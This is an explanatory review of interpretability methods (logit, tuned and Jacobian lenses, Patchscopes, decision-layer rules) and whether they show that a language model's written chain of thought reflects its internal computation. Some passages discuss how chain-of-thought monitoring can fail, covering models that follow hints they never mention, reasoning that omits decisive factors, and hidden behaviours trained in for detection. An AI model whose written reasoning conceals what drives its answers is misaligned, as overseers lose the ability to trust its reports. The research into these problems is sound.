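# Whether intermediate-layer analysis shows that stated chain-of-thought reasoning reflects internal computation

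## Written reasoning, network layers and what it means for one to reflect the other

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. Models do better on many mathematical and logical problems when they write one, and since 2024 developers have trained "reasoning models" that routinely produce long ones. The text also looks like an account of how the model reached its answer, and many people treat it as one. AI companies, for example, scan it for signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on the technique from 2024 and 2025. They estimated that about 22% of the papers base a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text describes what the network computes.

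That assumption is disputed. A network computes with long lists of numbers, and the sentences it produces are only one product of that computation. Some researchers have therefore looked for the point in the network's intermediate layers where the answer can first be read, and inferred from it whether the written steps contributed anything. To judge that inference, we need to know something about how the network runs and decide what "reflects" should mean.

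### Depth and position

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current models are transformers, and the usual description of their internals goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). An embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred to tens of thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The running total, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream, keeps whatever earlier layers added unless a later one cancels it. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model draws its next token using those scores.

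Each layer has two parts. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, then works on the vector at one token alone. Leaving out some rescaling, the residual stream at a given token after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}$$

as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set it out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Only the attention term draws on other tokens, and in these models it can look back but never ahead.

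All the model's layers run once for every token it writes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* uses the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A model might write that the third side is √169 = 13, and then that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. Writing each of those numbers takes at least one full pass through all the layers. A 96-layer model that writes a thousand tokens of reasoning produces 96,000 residual-stream vectors, one for each layer at each token. Anyone looking for the answer in these vectors has to choose both a depth, which is the layer within a pass, and a position, which is the token in the text.

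The word "early" can refer to depth in the network or position in the text, which causes much confusion. If "30" becomes legible at layer 60 of 96 in the pass that prints "30", it is early in depth. But that pass could draw on the entire written derivation from its first layer, so the reading doesn't show whether the derivation was necessary. If "30" is instead legible at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, it is early in position, and this is evidence about what the written steps were for.

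### A report and a working memory

After writing each token, the model adds it to the input and runs again. If $S_k$ is the text so far and $M$ is the network, the next state is $S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$, where $\oplus$ appends the new token to the text. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare this to a person who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word in each interval, so anything the person will need later has to be on the board.

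The comparison leaves out the key-value cache, which stores the vectors that attention computed at earlier tokens so that later passes can read them. Levy and colleagues correctly point out that the network could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens, but what it recomputes need not be anything a reader could find in the text. If the network works out "30" while processing the last token of the question, attention can make that result available at every later token, so it can affect the answer even if the number never appears in the derivation.

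The silent route only carries information up through the layers, so a vector at layer 40 can feed layer 41 and above at later tokens, but never layer 10. Only a written token, which enters at the bottom of the stack, carries a result back to the first layer. An unwritten chain of dependent steps therefore cannot have more steps than the model has layers, however long the text is. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that on sufficiently hard tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory. They distinguish this necessity from a propensity to reason in writing, which a model may show even on tasks that do not require it. They add that other relevant reasoning may stay out of the text even when the task is hard.

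A program can depend on its working memory even when that memory is a poor report of what the program does. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes each Catalan number from all the earlier ones. Once it has recorded 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, it needs every entry to compute the next number, 42, but the rule it applied can't be read off the list. The program could also compute two numbers at a time and record only the second, or add 10 to every number it stores and subtract it again on reading. By analogy, the words in a chain of thought might work for the network in a way that has little to do with their ordinary meaning. This argument establishes only a possibility, and it is unclear how much of it applies to actual models. Korbak and colleagues expect training on human text to leave models with a strong tendency to use words much as people do, and *State over Tokens* itself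 allows for that hypothesis.

Users may not see the raw text that serves as the model's working memory. *Beyond Training* (2026), which catalogues the controls that AI vendors offer, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models return summaries instead of this text, and that several Anthropic models omit the reasoning by default. Even an accurate summary cannot have affected the answer, because the model's later passes use the raw text, so the question about intermediate layers concerns the raw text.

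### Plausible, complete, load-bearing, in order

Someone who asks whether a chain of thought is genuine may have any of four properties in mind, and they come apart in practice.

Plausibility is how convincing the text is to a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished it from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and noted that either can occur without the other. Their example was a system with an extra component that learns to generate explanations from ones written by humans. Its explanations will sound convincing even though nothing connects them to the decision they supposedly explain.

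Written reasoning is complete if it mentions the factors that mattered to the answer. It can't reasonably be expected to include everything, since a full account would amount to a transcript of the forward pass. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) ask that the text name the key factors that shaped the answer, but they concede that which factors count as key remains underspecified.

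A reasoning step is load-bearing if removing or altering it would change the answer, but removal and alteration test different things. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model needs its reasoning from whether the reasoning, once it contains an error, constrains what comes next. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran both tests on five small models. On a task that involved spotting anachronisms in statements about historical events, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most a fifth of the answers, but replacing it with a misleading argument changed more than half in every model. The reasoning could therefore influence answers that the models usually reached without it. Barez and colleagues also discuss work by Pfau and colleagues in which some models, with suitable training, used meaningless filler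 tokens to solve problems they otherwise couldn't. A token can therefore help by giving the network another pass, regardless of what the token means.

The fourth property is order, meaning that the text reaches its results when the network does. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, measure this by comparing the step at which the answer can first be read inside the model with the step at which the text first states it. They present the result as a measure of timing rather than of faithfulness as a whole. They label steps that come after the internal answer has stabilised "confabulated", but caution that such steps may still serve a function their measure does not detect. Order is also the least well defined of the four properties, because much of a transformer's computation runs in parallel. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku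 adds 36 and 59, they found one pathway for the rough size of the sum operating alongside others for exact calculation. When asked for its method, the model described the schoolbook procedure of carrying the one. No sequential account could have matched the order of that computation, because the pathways ran in parallel.

A medical experiment by Bürger and colleagues shows most clearly how far these properties can diverge. They gave models hard diagnostic cases and kept those in which the chance of a correct answer without written reasoning was below 1%, so that the text was necessary. Then they compared how often the models got the diagnosis right with and without a given fact about the patient. The patient's sex had influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, but the reasoning almost never mentioned that influence. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes the general point that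 a text can be necessary for an answer and still omit information from the question that influenced it.

### A definition and two test cases

Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation, meaning a simplified causal account that may omit details but must be accurate about what it includes. They break this into four criteria. Causal relevance requires that the stated steps affect the answer, so a step fails if negating it leaves the answer unchanged. Causal dependence requires that the conclusion depend on those steps and not on some unstated factor. Completeness requires that the text include every critical cause. Soundness requires that the reasoning meet ordinary standards such as logical validity.

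Soundness fits badly with the other criteria for faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* first says that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason incorrectly, but then lists all four criteria as jointly necessary. The first position is better, because an accurate report of a fallacy is still accurate. Without soundness, written reasoning counts as faithful if the steps it states helped to produce the answer in the way it states, and if it omits nothing that decided the answer. It need not be plausible, and its steps must follow the order of the internal computation only where the text implies an order.

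A student who sees the triangle problem in an exam might know at once that the answer is 30 and write out the derivation only because the examiners want one. Whether the derivation is faithful depends on what the student would do after making a slip in it. If the student would give whatever answer the last line produced, even 31, the derivation determines the written answer and is a fair account of it, although the student had an answer in mind from the start. If the student would write 30 regardless of the lines above, the derivation is for show. Looking into the student's head just after they read the question would not distinguish these cases, because they would have 30 in mind in both.

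The second student is not obviously worse. Cox and colleagues make a similar observation about models. If a model makes a mistake in its scratchpad but still gives the answer it has good grounds for, its reasoning is unfaithful, yet its developers would perhaps prefer that behaviour. Faithfulness means that the text can be trusted as an account of how the model reached its answer, and it is a poor guide to the quality of that answer.

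The other test case is a model that follows a hint it never mentions. Barez and colleagues imagine adding a false line to the triangle problem, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model may write its steps about Pythagoras as before, copy 32 into the last step, and answer 32 without saying where the number came from. The written addition did not produce the 32, and the text omits the false line that did, so the written reasoning fails on both counts.

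Zaman and Srivastava (2025) present a harder case in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They found that a hint can change the written reasoning without appearing in it, and that the changed reasoning then carries part of the hint's influence to the answer. They call such reasoning incomplete rather than unfaithful. Under the definition above, it is unfaithful if the hint decided the answer, so the disagreement is partly about terminology. But their result does show that a hint's absence from the written reasoning doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect on the answer.

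### From an early answer to unused reasoning

A reader of intermediate-layer studies might infer that if an analyst can read the answer from the network's internal vectors early on, the network has already determined the answer. The reader might then conclude that the written reasoning did nothing to produce it.

"Early" must mean early in position here, for the reason given above. Cox and colleagues take their reading at the last token before the reasoning begins, and call the reasoning "post-hoc" when the answer is determined by then. Li and colleagues take readings at every step of the text. Each "therefore" also needs its own evidence. An answer that can be read at the start may be a leaning that the text later overturns, and even a firm answer may belong to the first kind of student.

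Researchers have two sorts of tool for supplying that evidence. Some only read. A probe is a small classifier that they train to predict something, such as the final answer, from internal vectors, and the various "lenses" translate an intermediate vector directly into words. Readings of this sort establish a correlation. The others intervene:

- Patching replaces an internal vector in one run with the corresponding vector from another run, to see what changes.
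- Steering adds a chosen direction $w$ to a vector, giving $h + \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.
- Ablation takes a direction out. For a direction $d$ of length one, it turns $h$ into $h - (h \cdot d)\,d$.

If changing an early vector changes the final answer, the vector had some causal role, which a probe alone cannot establish. The last step of the inference needs further evidence, because changing an internal vector may change the answer by first changing what the model writes.

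## Reading a word out of an intermediate layer

An analyst who says that "30" can be read at layer 60 needs a rule for turning that layer's residual-stream vector into words. The model already has such a rule for its last layer, the unembedding matrix, and the methods known as lenses all use it. They differ in what they do to the intermediate vector before applying the matrix, so a word produced by one lens is evidence of something different from the same word produced by another.

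### The logit lens

The simplest choice is to do nothing first. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers and 1,600 numbers in each vector. The procedure takes the vector $h_\ell$ at one token after layer $\ell$ and applies the normalisation that the model uses before its unembedding, which rescales the vector. It then multiplies by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, and the softmax function converts the resulting scores to probabilities, giving each token a share proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$:

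$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, make explicit what this leaves out. If $F_k$ is everything that layer $k$ adds to the residual stream and $L$ is the last layer, the model's actual output is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\big(h_\ell + \textstyle\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k\big)\Big)$$

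and the logit lens sets the sum to zero. A reading is therefore the output the model would give if the remaining layers added nothing.

In GPT-2, readings from the earliest layers were nonsense or shallow guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech, but by the middle layers they were often close to the final prediction. When the text broke off at "an aut", the reading was "autoreceptor" at an intermediate layer before it settled at "autoregressive" in later layers.

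An intermediate layer need not use the same coordinates as the final layer. In a post, nostalgebraist pointed out that a network could perform exactly the same computation while rotating its vectors at every layer. No information would be lost, but the words read out of intermediate layers would be gibberish. The post suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, and training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both make the network more likely to keep the same coordinates throughout.

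Intermediate layers are easier to read in GPT-2 than in some other models. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top reading in more than half of the layers was often just the input token.

They also found that the logit lens systematically favours some tokens over others. To measure this, they averaged the probability of each token $v$ over a large body of text, once for the model's final output, $p(v)$, and once for the lens at a given layer, $q_\ell(v)$. They then computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

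$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

An unbiased lens would score zero, but for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B the logit lens scored 4 to 5 bits, so it typically understated the probability of the tokens the model favours by a factor of 16 to 32. By comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models in the comparison, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. With a bias this large, a rise in the probability of "eight" from one layer to the next may reflect the bias shrinking rather than the model coming closer to an answer.

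### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct these faults. If the later layers add something far from zero on average, zero is a poor stand-in for them, so the tuned lens learns a constant vector $b_\ell$ to use instead. And because the coordinates drift from layer to layer, it also learns a matrix $A_\ell$ that translates from the coordinates of layer $\ell$ to those of the last layer. The reading is then a logit lens applied to the translated vector:

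$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Each layer gets its own matrix and constant. Training leaves the model itself untouched and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, so as to minimise the average divergence between the model's final output and the reading:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{final output}\,\|\,\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\Big]$$

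Training the lens took 250 steps of about 260,000 tokens each. It had much less bias than the logit lens, and its readings predicted text better at every depth in models of up to 20 billion parameters.

The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's own output, right or wrong, rather than the correct next word. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training would not reward the lens for learning information the model lacks. The lens can still compute at layer 40 what the network computes only at layer 60, because training rewards the use of any information in the vector that helps predict the final output. A tuned-lens reading is the best prediction of the final output that a simple map can make from the vector at layer $\ell$.

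### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, proposed a translation that involves no training to predict the output in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method starts from the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that describes how a very small change to the vector at layer $\ell$ affects the network's final vector. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th number in the final vector changes as the $j$-th number at layer $\ell$ changes.

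The Jacobian depends on the text, since later layers treat the same vector differently in different contexts. Gurnee and colleagues wanted a general description of what a vector inclines the model to say, so they averaged over a thousand sequences of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long. They also averaged over positions. A change at token $t$ affects the final vector at that token and, through attention, at every later token $t'$, and all of these effects go into the average:

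$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\;t,\;t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

This gives one matrix per layer. Reading a vector then means multiplying it by that matrix and continuing as with the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the vector unchanged. The Jacobian lens lists the words that the vector makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average across contexts.

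Implementations differ slightly from the formula. Gurnee and colleagues took the derivatives at the second-to-last layer by default, because including the last one sometimes added noise. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that the reference code sums over later positions instead of averaging, and skips the first 16 tokens of each sequence because their vectors are atypical. If all sequences have the same length and every pair of positions counts equally, using the sum changes the result only by a constant factor, which the normalisation removes.

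The averaging is less innocent than it looks. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show for four open models that the average Jacobian need not resemble any of the individual Jacobians that went into it. To explain what survives, they take a direction $v$ of length one and split the strength of the lens's response to it into three factors:

$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\cdot\rho_\tau(v)\cdot\rho_c(v)$$

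Here $a(v)$ is the average size of the effect that a change along $v$ has on the final vectors. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1: $\rho_\tau$ measures how consistent the effect is across later tokens, and $\rho_c$ measures how consistent it is across contexts. A direction that raised the score of "eight" in half of all contexts and lowered it equally in the other half would have a large $a$ but a $\rho_c$ of zero, so the lens would miss it. The lens is therefore well suited to concepts that the model handles uniformly, such as the topic of a document. It is less suited to an intermediate result whose meaning depends on a rule in the prompt, such as "today is opposite day", an example from Ostrow and colleagues.

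### A worked example

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of two words, "eight" and "six", and uses vectors of two numbers. The unembedding vector is $(1, 0)$ for "eight" and $(0, 1)$ for "six", so the first number in the final vector is the score for "eight" and the second is the score for "six". The layers after layer $\ell$ swap the two numbers, and the vector at layer $\ell$ is $h = (0.2,\ 1.0)$. This example ignores normalisation.

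The logit lens takes $h$ as it stands. "Six" scores 1.0 and "eight" scores 0.2, so the reading is "six", with probability

$$\frac{e^{1.0}}{e^{1.0}+e^{0.2}} \approx 0.69$$

The Jacobian of a swap is the matrix that performs it, and it is the same in every context, so the average is exact:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Jh = (1.0,\ 0.2)$$

The Jacobian lens therefore assigns "eight" a probability of 0.69, and the model then outputs "eight". The logit lens failed because it decoded the intermediate vector as if it were already in the last layer's coordinates.

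A tuned lens would work equally well here, because the map that best predicts the output is the same swap. To distinguish it from the Jacobian lens, the example needs a computation that happens in a later layer. Suppose the vector has a third number, $c$, that no later layer uses and that doesn't affect either word's score. Suppose also that a later attention head uses information from another token to add to the score for "six", and that in the training text the amount it adds always happens to be three times $c$. With $h = (0.2,\ 1.0,\ 0.5)$, the head adds 1.5 to the score for "six". The final scores are then 1.0 for "eight" and 1.7 for "six", and the model outputs "six" with probability 0.67.

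The tuned lens can learn to add $3c$ to the score for "six". It will then read "six" at layer $\ell$, before the head has fetched anything. The Jacobian lens still reads "eight", since changing $c$ changes nothing later on. Neither reading is a mistake. The tuned lens correctly predicts the output, while the Jacobian lens correctly describes what this vector contributes to it. (The logit lens also reads "six", but only by luck.)

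### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in a real model when they compared the three lenses on a two-step question put to Claude Sonnet 4.5. From lower to upper layers, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red", the answer. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but produced fragments such as "vah" below 58% of the network's depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the depth onwards, and "Mars" appeared only lower down its list, in some layers. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the tuned lens can use early signals to predict what kind of word the answer will be, and then gives the most likely word of that kind. Its "red" may therefore reflect little more than how common the colour is as an answer.

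This is a serious problem for anyone testing for hidden steps, which are intermediate results that the model computes but doesn't write down. A lens that replaces "Mars" with "red" hides the intermediate result, so the analyst might conclude that the model retrieved the answer directly. The analyst would also place the answer at too early a layer, because the lens did part of the inference. If the lens helped determine the answer, being able to read it at that layer doesn't show that the network had already determined it.

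The two fitted lenses differ in that one captures correlation and the other causation. Stein's lemma, a result in statistics, gives conditions under which they would largely agree. If the vectors followed a Gaussian distribution and the output depended only on the vector, the least-squares linear predictor of the output would have the average Jacobian as its slope. Gurnee and colleagues note that neither condition holds in a transformer. The toy example violates the second because part of the output comes from another token.

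*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside interpretability researcher, offers a more intuitive account. Regression predicts what the last layer will probably represent, given that the current layer represents basketball, so it picks up every association that later layers might compute. A Jacobian measures how a tiny increase in "basketball" would change the model's output, and that increase is too small to trigger the further processing. This can't be the whole explanation, because if later layers look up the number of legs on a spider in a way that responds smoothly to small changes, the lookup will show up in the Jacobian too. Averaging presumably also helps filter out such lookups, because spiders come up in ordinary text far more often than the question of how many legs they have.

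There is some further evidence that fitting a lens to predict the output causes the skipping. Gurnee and colleagues also built a "template lens" for words that span several tokens. They collected passages that end just before a given word, averaged the model's vectors at the final token, and used the result, after some statistical correction, as the direction for that word. This method uses no derivatives, so it is also correlational, and it also sometimes skipped to the answer in early layers.

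The tuned lens relies at least partly on directions that the model itself uses. Belrose and colleagues removed the directions that most influenced the lens's readings from the model's own vectors and found that this changed the model's output disproportionately. On two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues found that removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate result changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing the tuned lens's or the logit lens's direction for the same word.

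Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity, and almost all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from the constant $b_\ell$. That constant is the same for every input, so it adds no information about the particular prompt.

### The next word or a later one

All three lenses can be applied at any depth and position, but the logit lens and the tuned lens both predict the next token, which limits what they can show about written reasoning. Suppose a model has just read the last token of the triangle problem and is about to begin its derivation with "First". Even if it has already worked out that the perimeter is 30, these two lenses should produce "First". The answer may be missing from their output only because the model won't write it next.

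The Jacobian lens also counts effects on later tokens, so in principle it can detect an answer that the model is storing for later use. Most of its measured advantage over the logit lens seems to come from these later effects. As the commissioned review notes, versions restricted to the current token do only slightly better than the logit lens in Gurnee and colleagues' tests.

It is less clear how far ahead the lens can reach. The standard version is averaged over sequences of 128 tokens, so it includes no effects on tokens more than 127 positions away, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) also reports that the Jacobians are largest between nearby tokens and at a few particular positions, and proposes building the lens only from the pairs of tokens with the largest Jacobians. The lens might still pick up a distant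 answer if the model represents "a number I will say eventually" in the same way as "a number I will say soon", but the way the lens is built does not guarantee this.

Numbers are also hard to read with a lens, because a lens ranks single tokens and many models split numbers into digits. In such a model, "30" is not in the vocabulary, so an analyst could see at most a "3".

### Patchscopes

Barez and colleagues discuss the lenses alongside Patchscopes, a family of methods that use the language model itself to explain the vector. The analyst inserts the vector into a second run of the model, on a prompt designed to elicit a description, such as an instruction to repeat or describe a word. The model then continues the text as if the vector were part of its input.

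Patchscopes can output a phrase or a sentence, so it can express ideas that no single token captures. Gurnee and colleagues warn that methods that produce free text need more compute and risk confabulation, meaning fluent descriptions of things the vector does not contain. The second run can also mislead a test of hidden steps, because it passes the vector through many more layers, which can continue the computation. A vector that contains only "spider" could therefore produce "eight" even if the original run had not reached "eight" at that point.

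### Independent checks of the Jacobian lens

In their own comparison, Gurnee and colleagues used six sets of prompts that required the model to compute a known intermediate concept, one that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. They counted how often each lens placed that concept among its top-ranked words at any layer. The Jacobian lens came first on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them, including the two-step questions. The tuned lens came last overall. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse at this than even the logit lens through most of the network. The team regards the Jacobian lens's weaker prediction as a virtue, since it was not built to anticipate the output.

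Those tests used Anthropic's own Claude models. For the commissioned review, the reviewer and two junior colleagues fitted a Jacobian lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 sequences. They had to write new test prompts to suit a weaker model. The reviewer concludes that the core claims replicated, but the detailed results are mixed:

- Tests on multilingual prompts and on misspelled words worked.
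- Tests in which the model had to name or hold a concept on request gave weak or moderate effects.
- Two-step factual questions at first seemed to work, but replacing the final answer in the model's vectors turned out to be more effective than replacing the intermediate step.
- Poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of experimenter error or the model's limited ability.

The failure on arithmetic matters most here because much research on written reasoning uses math problems. Given the Qwen results, an analyst can't assume the lens will show intermediate numbers in an open model of this size.

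Results on smaller models are mixed. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the machine-learning site Hugging Face, compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replace it. This is only one prompt, but the result fits the pattern that Gurnee and colleagues describe.

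Petrowitsch and colleagues trained hidden behaviours into Qwen3.5-4B, compared its weights before and after, and used the Jacobian and logit lenses to turn the differences into words. In 10 of 12 settings, the Jacobian lens gave the word naming the hidden behaviour a better typical rank across layers than the logit lens did. It rarely gave a better rank when all the layers were combined, because it also raised the same unrelated words in many of them. A refined version by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, the J++-lens, improved the combined result in all 12 settings. It sorts the model's vectors into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each, and weights the clusters by how well they reveal known intermediate steps on practice questions. Because the weights are chosen to reveal intermediate steps, the lens's output is slightly weaker evidence that such steps exist, although adjusting only eight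 weights per layer can do little to create false ones.

The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2. An amateur tested both on the two smallest versions of the model, with 124 million and 355 million parameters, and measured how highly each lens ranked the token the model went on to predict. The Jacobian lens ranked that token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. It was also worse at predicting the tokens up to five places further on, where its design should have helped.

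The main result contradicts Gurnee and colleagues less than it seems to. They also found the Jacobian lens to be the worst of the three at predicting the next token. The lens is meant to find unspoken intermediate concepts, which the test on GPT-2 did not look for. GPT-2 is also the model on which the logit lens was first shown to work, so a better translation had less to correct. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sequence when fitting the Jacobian lens improved its typical rank in the early layers about twentyfold, though not by enough to match the other lenses.

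None of this fully explains the poor results on later tokens, and the size of the model may play a part. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know how the structure they found depends on scale. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, reports that the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens on all six of the original sets of prompts in a model with 800 million parameters. If that result holds up, small size alone can't be the reason, but that model is more than twice as large as the bigger GPT-2 in the failed test and comes from a later generation. The commissioned review recommends checking any newly fitted lens on questions that the model can answer without writing out its reasoning and whose intermediate step the analyst already knows. Such questions may be hard to find for GPT-2.

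## The layer at which an answer becomes dominant

A lens gives a ranked list of words at every layer. To say that a network reached its answer at layer 40, an analyst also needs a rule for when one word on those lists counts as dominant. The layer this rule selects is called the decision layer, and it can vary a great deal depending on the rule.

### Four rules and one example

Researchers have used at least four rules:

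- The first-top layer is the first layer at which the eventual answer ranks above every other token.
- The stays-top layer is the first layer from which the answer ranks top all the way to the end.
- The threshold layer is the first layer at which the answer's probability passes a set value, such as one half.
- The steepest-gain layer is the layer at which the answer's probability or rank improves most over the layer before.

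Suppose a network has eight layers, and a lens gives these probabilities for the eventual answer and its strongest rival:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual answer | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Strongest rival | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The answer first leads at layer 3, loses the lead at layer 4 and regains it for good at layer 5. Its probability passes one half at layer 6 and rises most, by 0.33, at layer 7. The four rules therefore give four different layers for the same forward pass and the same lens.

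Each rule has a weakness. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers can overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10, so the first-top layer may record only a temporary lead. The stays-top layer excludes temporary leads, but a single brief loss of the top rank in a late layer can shift it by many layers. The threshold layer depends on an arbitrary number. The steepest-gain layer depends on the scale used to measure gains. In the example, the largest proportional gain is at layer 3, where the probability rises sevenfold.

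The apparent depth at which an answer becomes dominant can depend on whether a study records the layer where the token first ranks top or the layer where it becomes final. In *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, Kongmanee (2025) gave GPT-2 several documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. The correct token first ranked top at similar layers wherever that document was placed, but it took more layers to become final when the document was in the middle. Recording only the first measure would have suggested that this harder arrangement had little effect on depth.

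### The Hard Decision Layer

The most direct claim that models have a fixed decision layer relies on the steepest-gain rule. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters: Granite-3.3-2B, Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They drew 100 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets, which ranged from common sense (CommonsenseQA) to graduate-level science (SuperGPQA). Every question had four options. The prompt asked for only the letter of the answer and ended with an open bracket so that the next token would be that letter.

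At that position they applied the logit lens to every layer and ranked the four letters from 1, the highest score, to 4. For each layer they then averaged, over all the questions in a dataset, the rank of the letter that the model finally chose. They define the Hard Decision Layer as the one that brings the steepest drop in this average. If $\bar r_\ell$ is the average rank at layer $\ell$, that means

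$$\ell_{\mathrm{HDL}} = \arg\max_{\ell}\,\big[\,\bar r_{\ell-1} - \bar r_{\ell}\,\big]$$

The paper's formula has the two terms in reverse order, which would pick the layer where the rank worsens most. The reported results match the paper's verbal definition, so the formula probably has a sign error.

These are the results on CommonsenseQA:

| Model | Decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy at last layer | Average rank of final choice, before and at the layer |
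|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 25 of 36 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 2.42, 1.01 |
| Llama | 18 of 32 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 2.54, 1.52 |
| Mistral | 20 of 32 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.97, 1.36 |
| Granite | 32 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 2.45, 1.73 |

The effect is clearest in Qwen. At layer 24, the final choice had an average rank of 2.42 among the answer letters, close to the 2.5 expected if their order were random. One layer later its average rank was 1.01, which means it already ranked first on 99 of the 100 questions. Accuracy rose by 0.61, the largest jump in the study.

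The change was less abrupt in the other models. Llama's accuracy rose by another 0.17 after its decision layer. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult academic questions, the answer it finally chose had an average rank of 1.97 at that layer, so the model is unlikely to have settled most of its answers by then. Before the decision layer, accuracy in Qwen, Llama and Granite was between 0.23 and 0.32 on every dataset, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. Mistral's accuracy before its decision layer was 0.45 on CommonsenseQA, which is well above chance even for a sample of 100.

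The size of the accuracy jumps is also unclear because two captions conflict. One describes the accuracies as averages over all the layers before and after the decision layer, while the other describes some of the same figures as readings from single layers on either side. The ranks don't have this ambiguity, and they support an abrupt change in Qwen.

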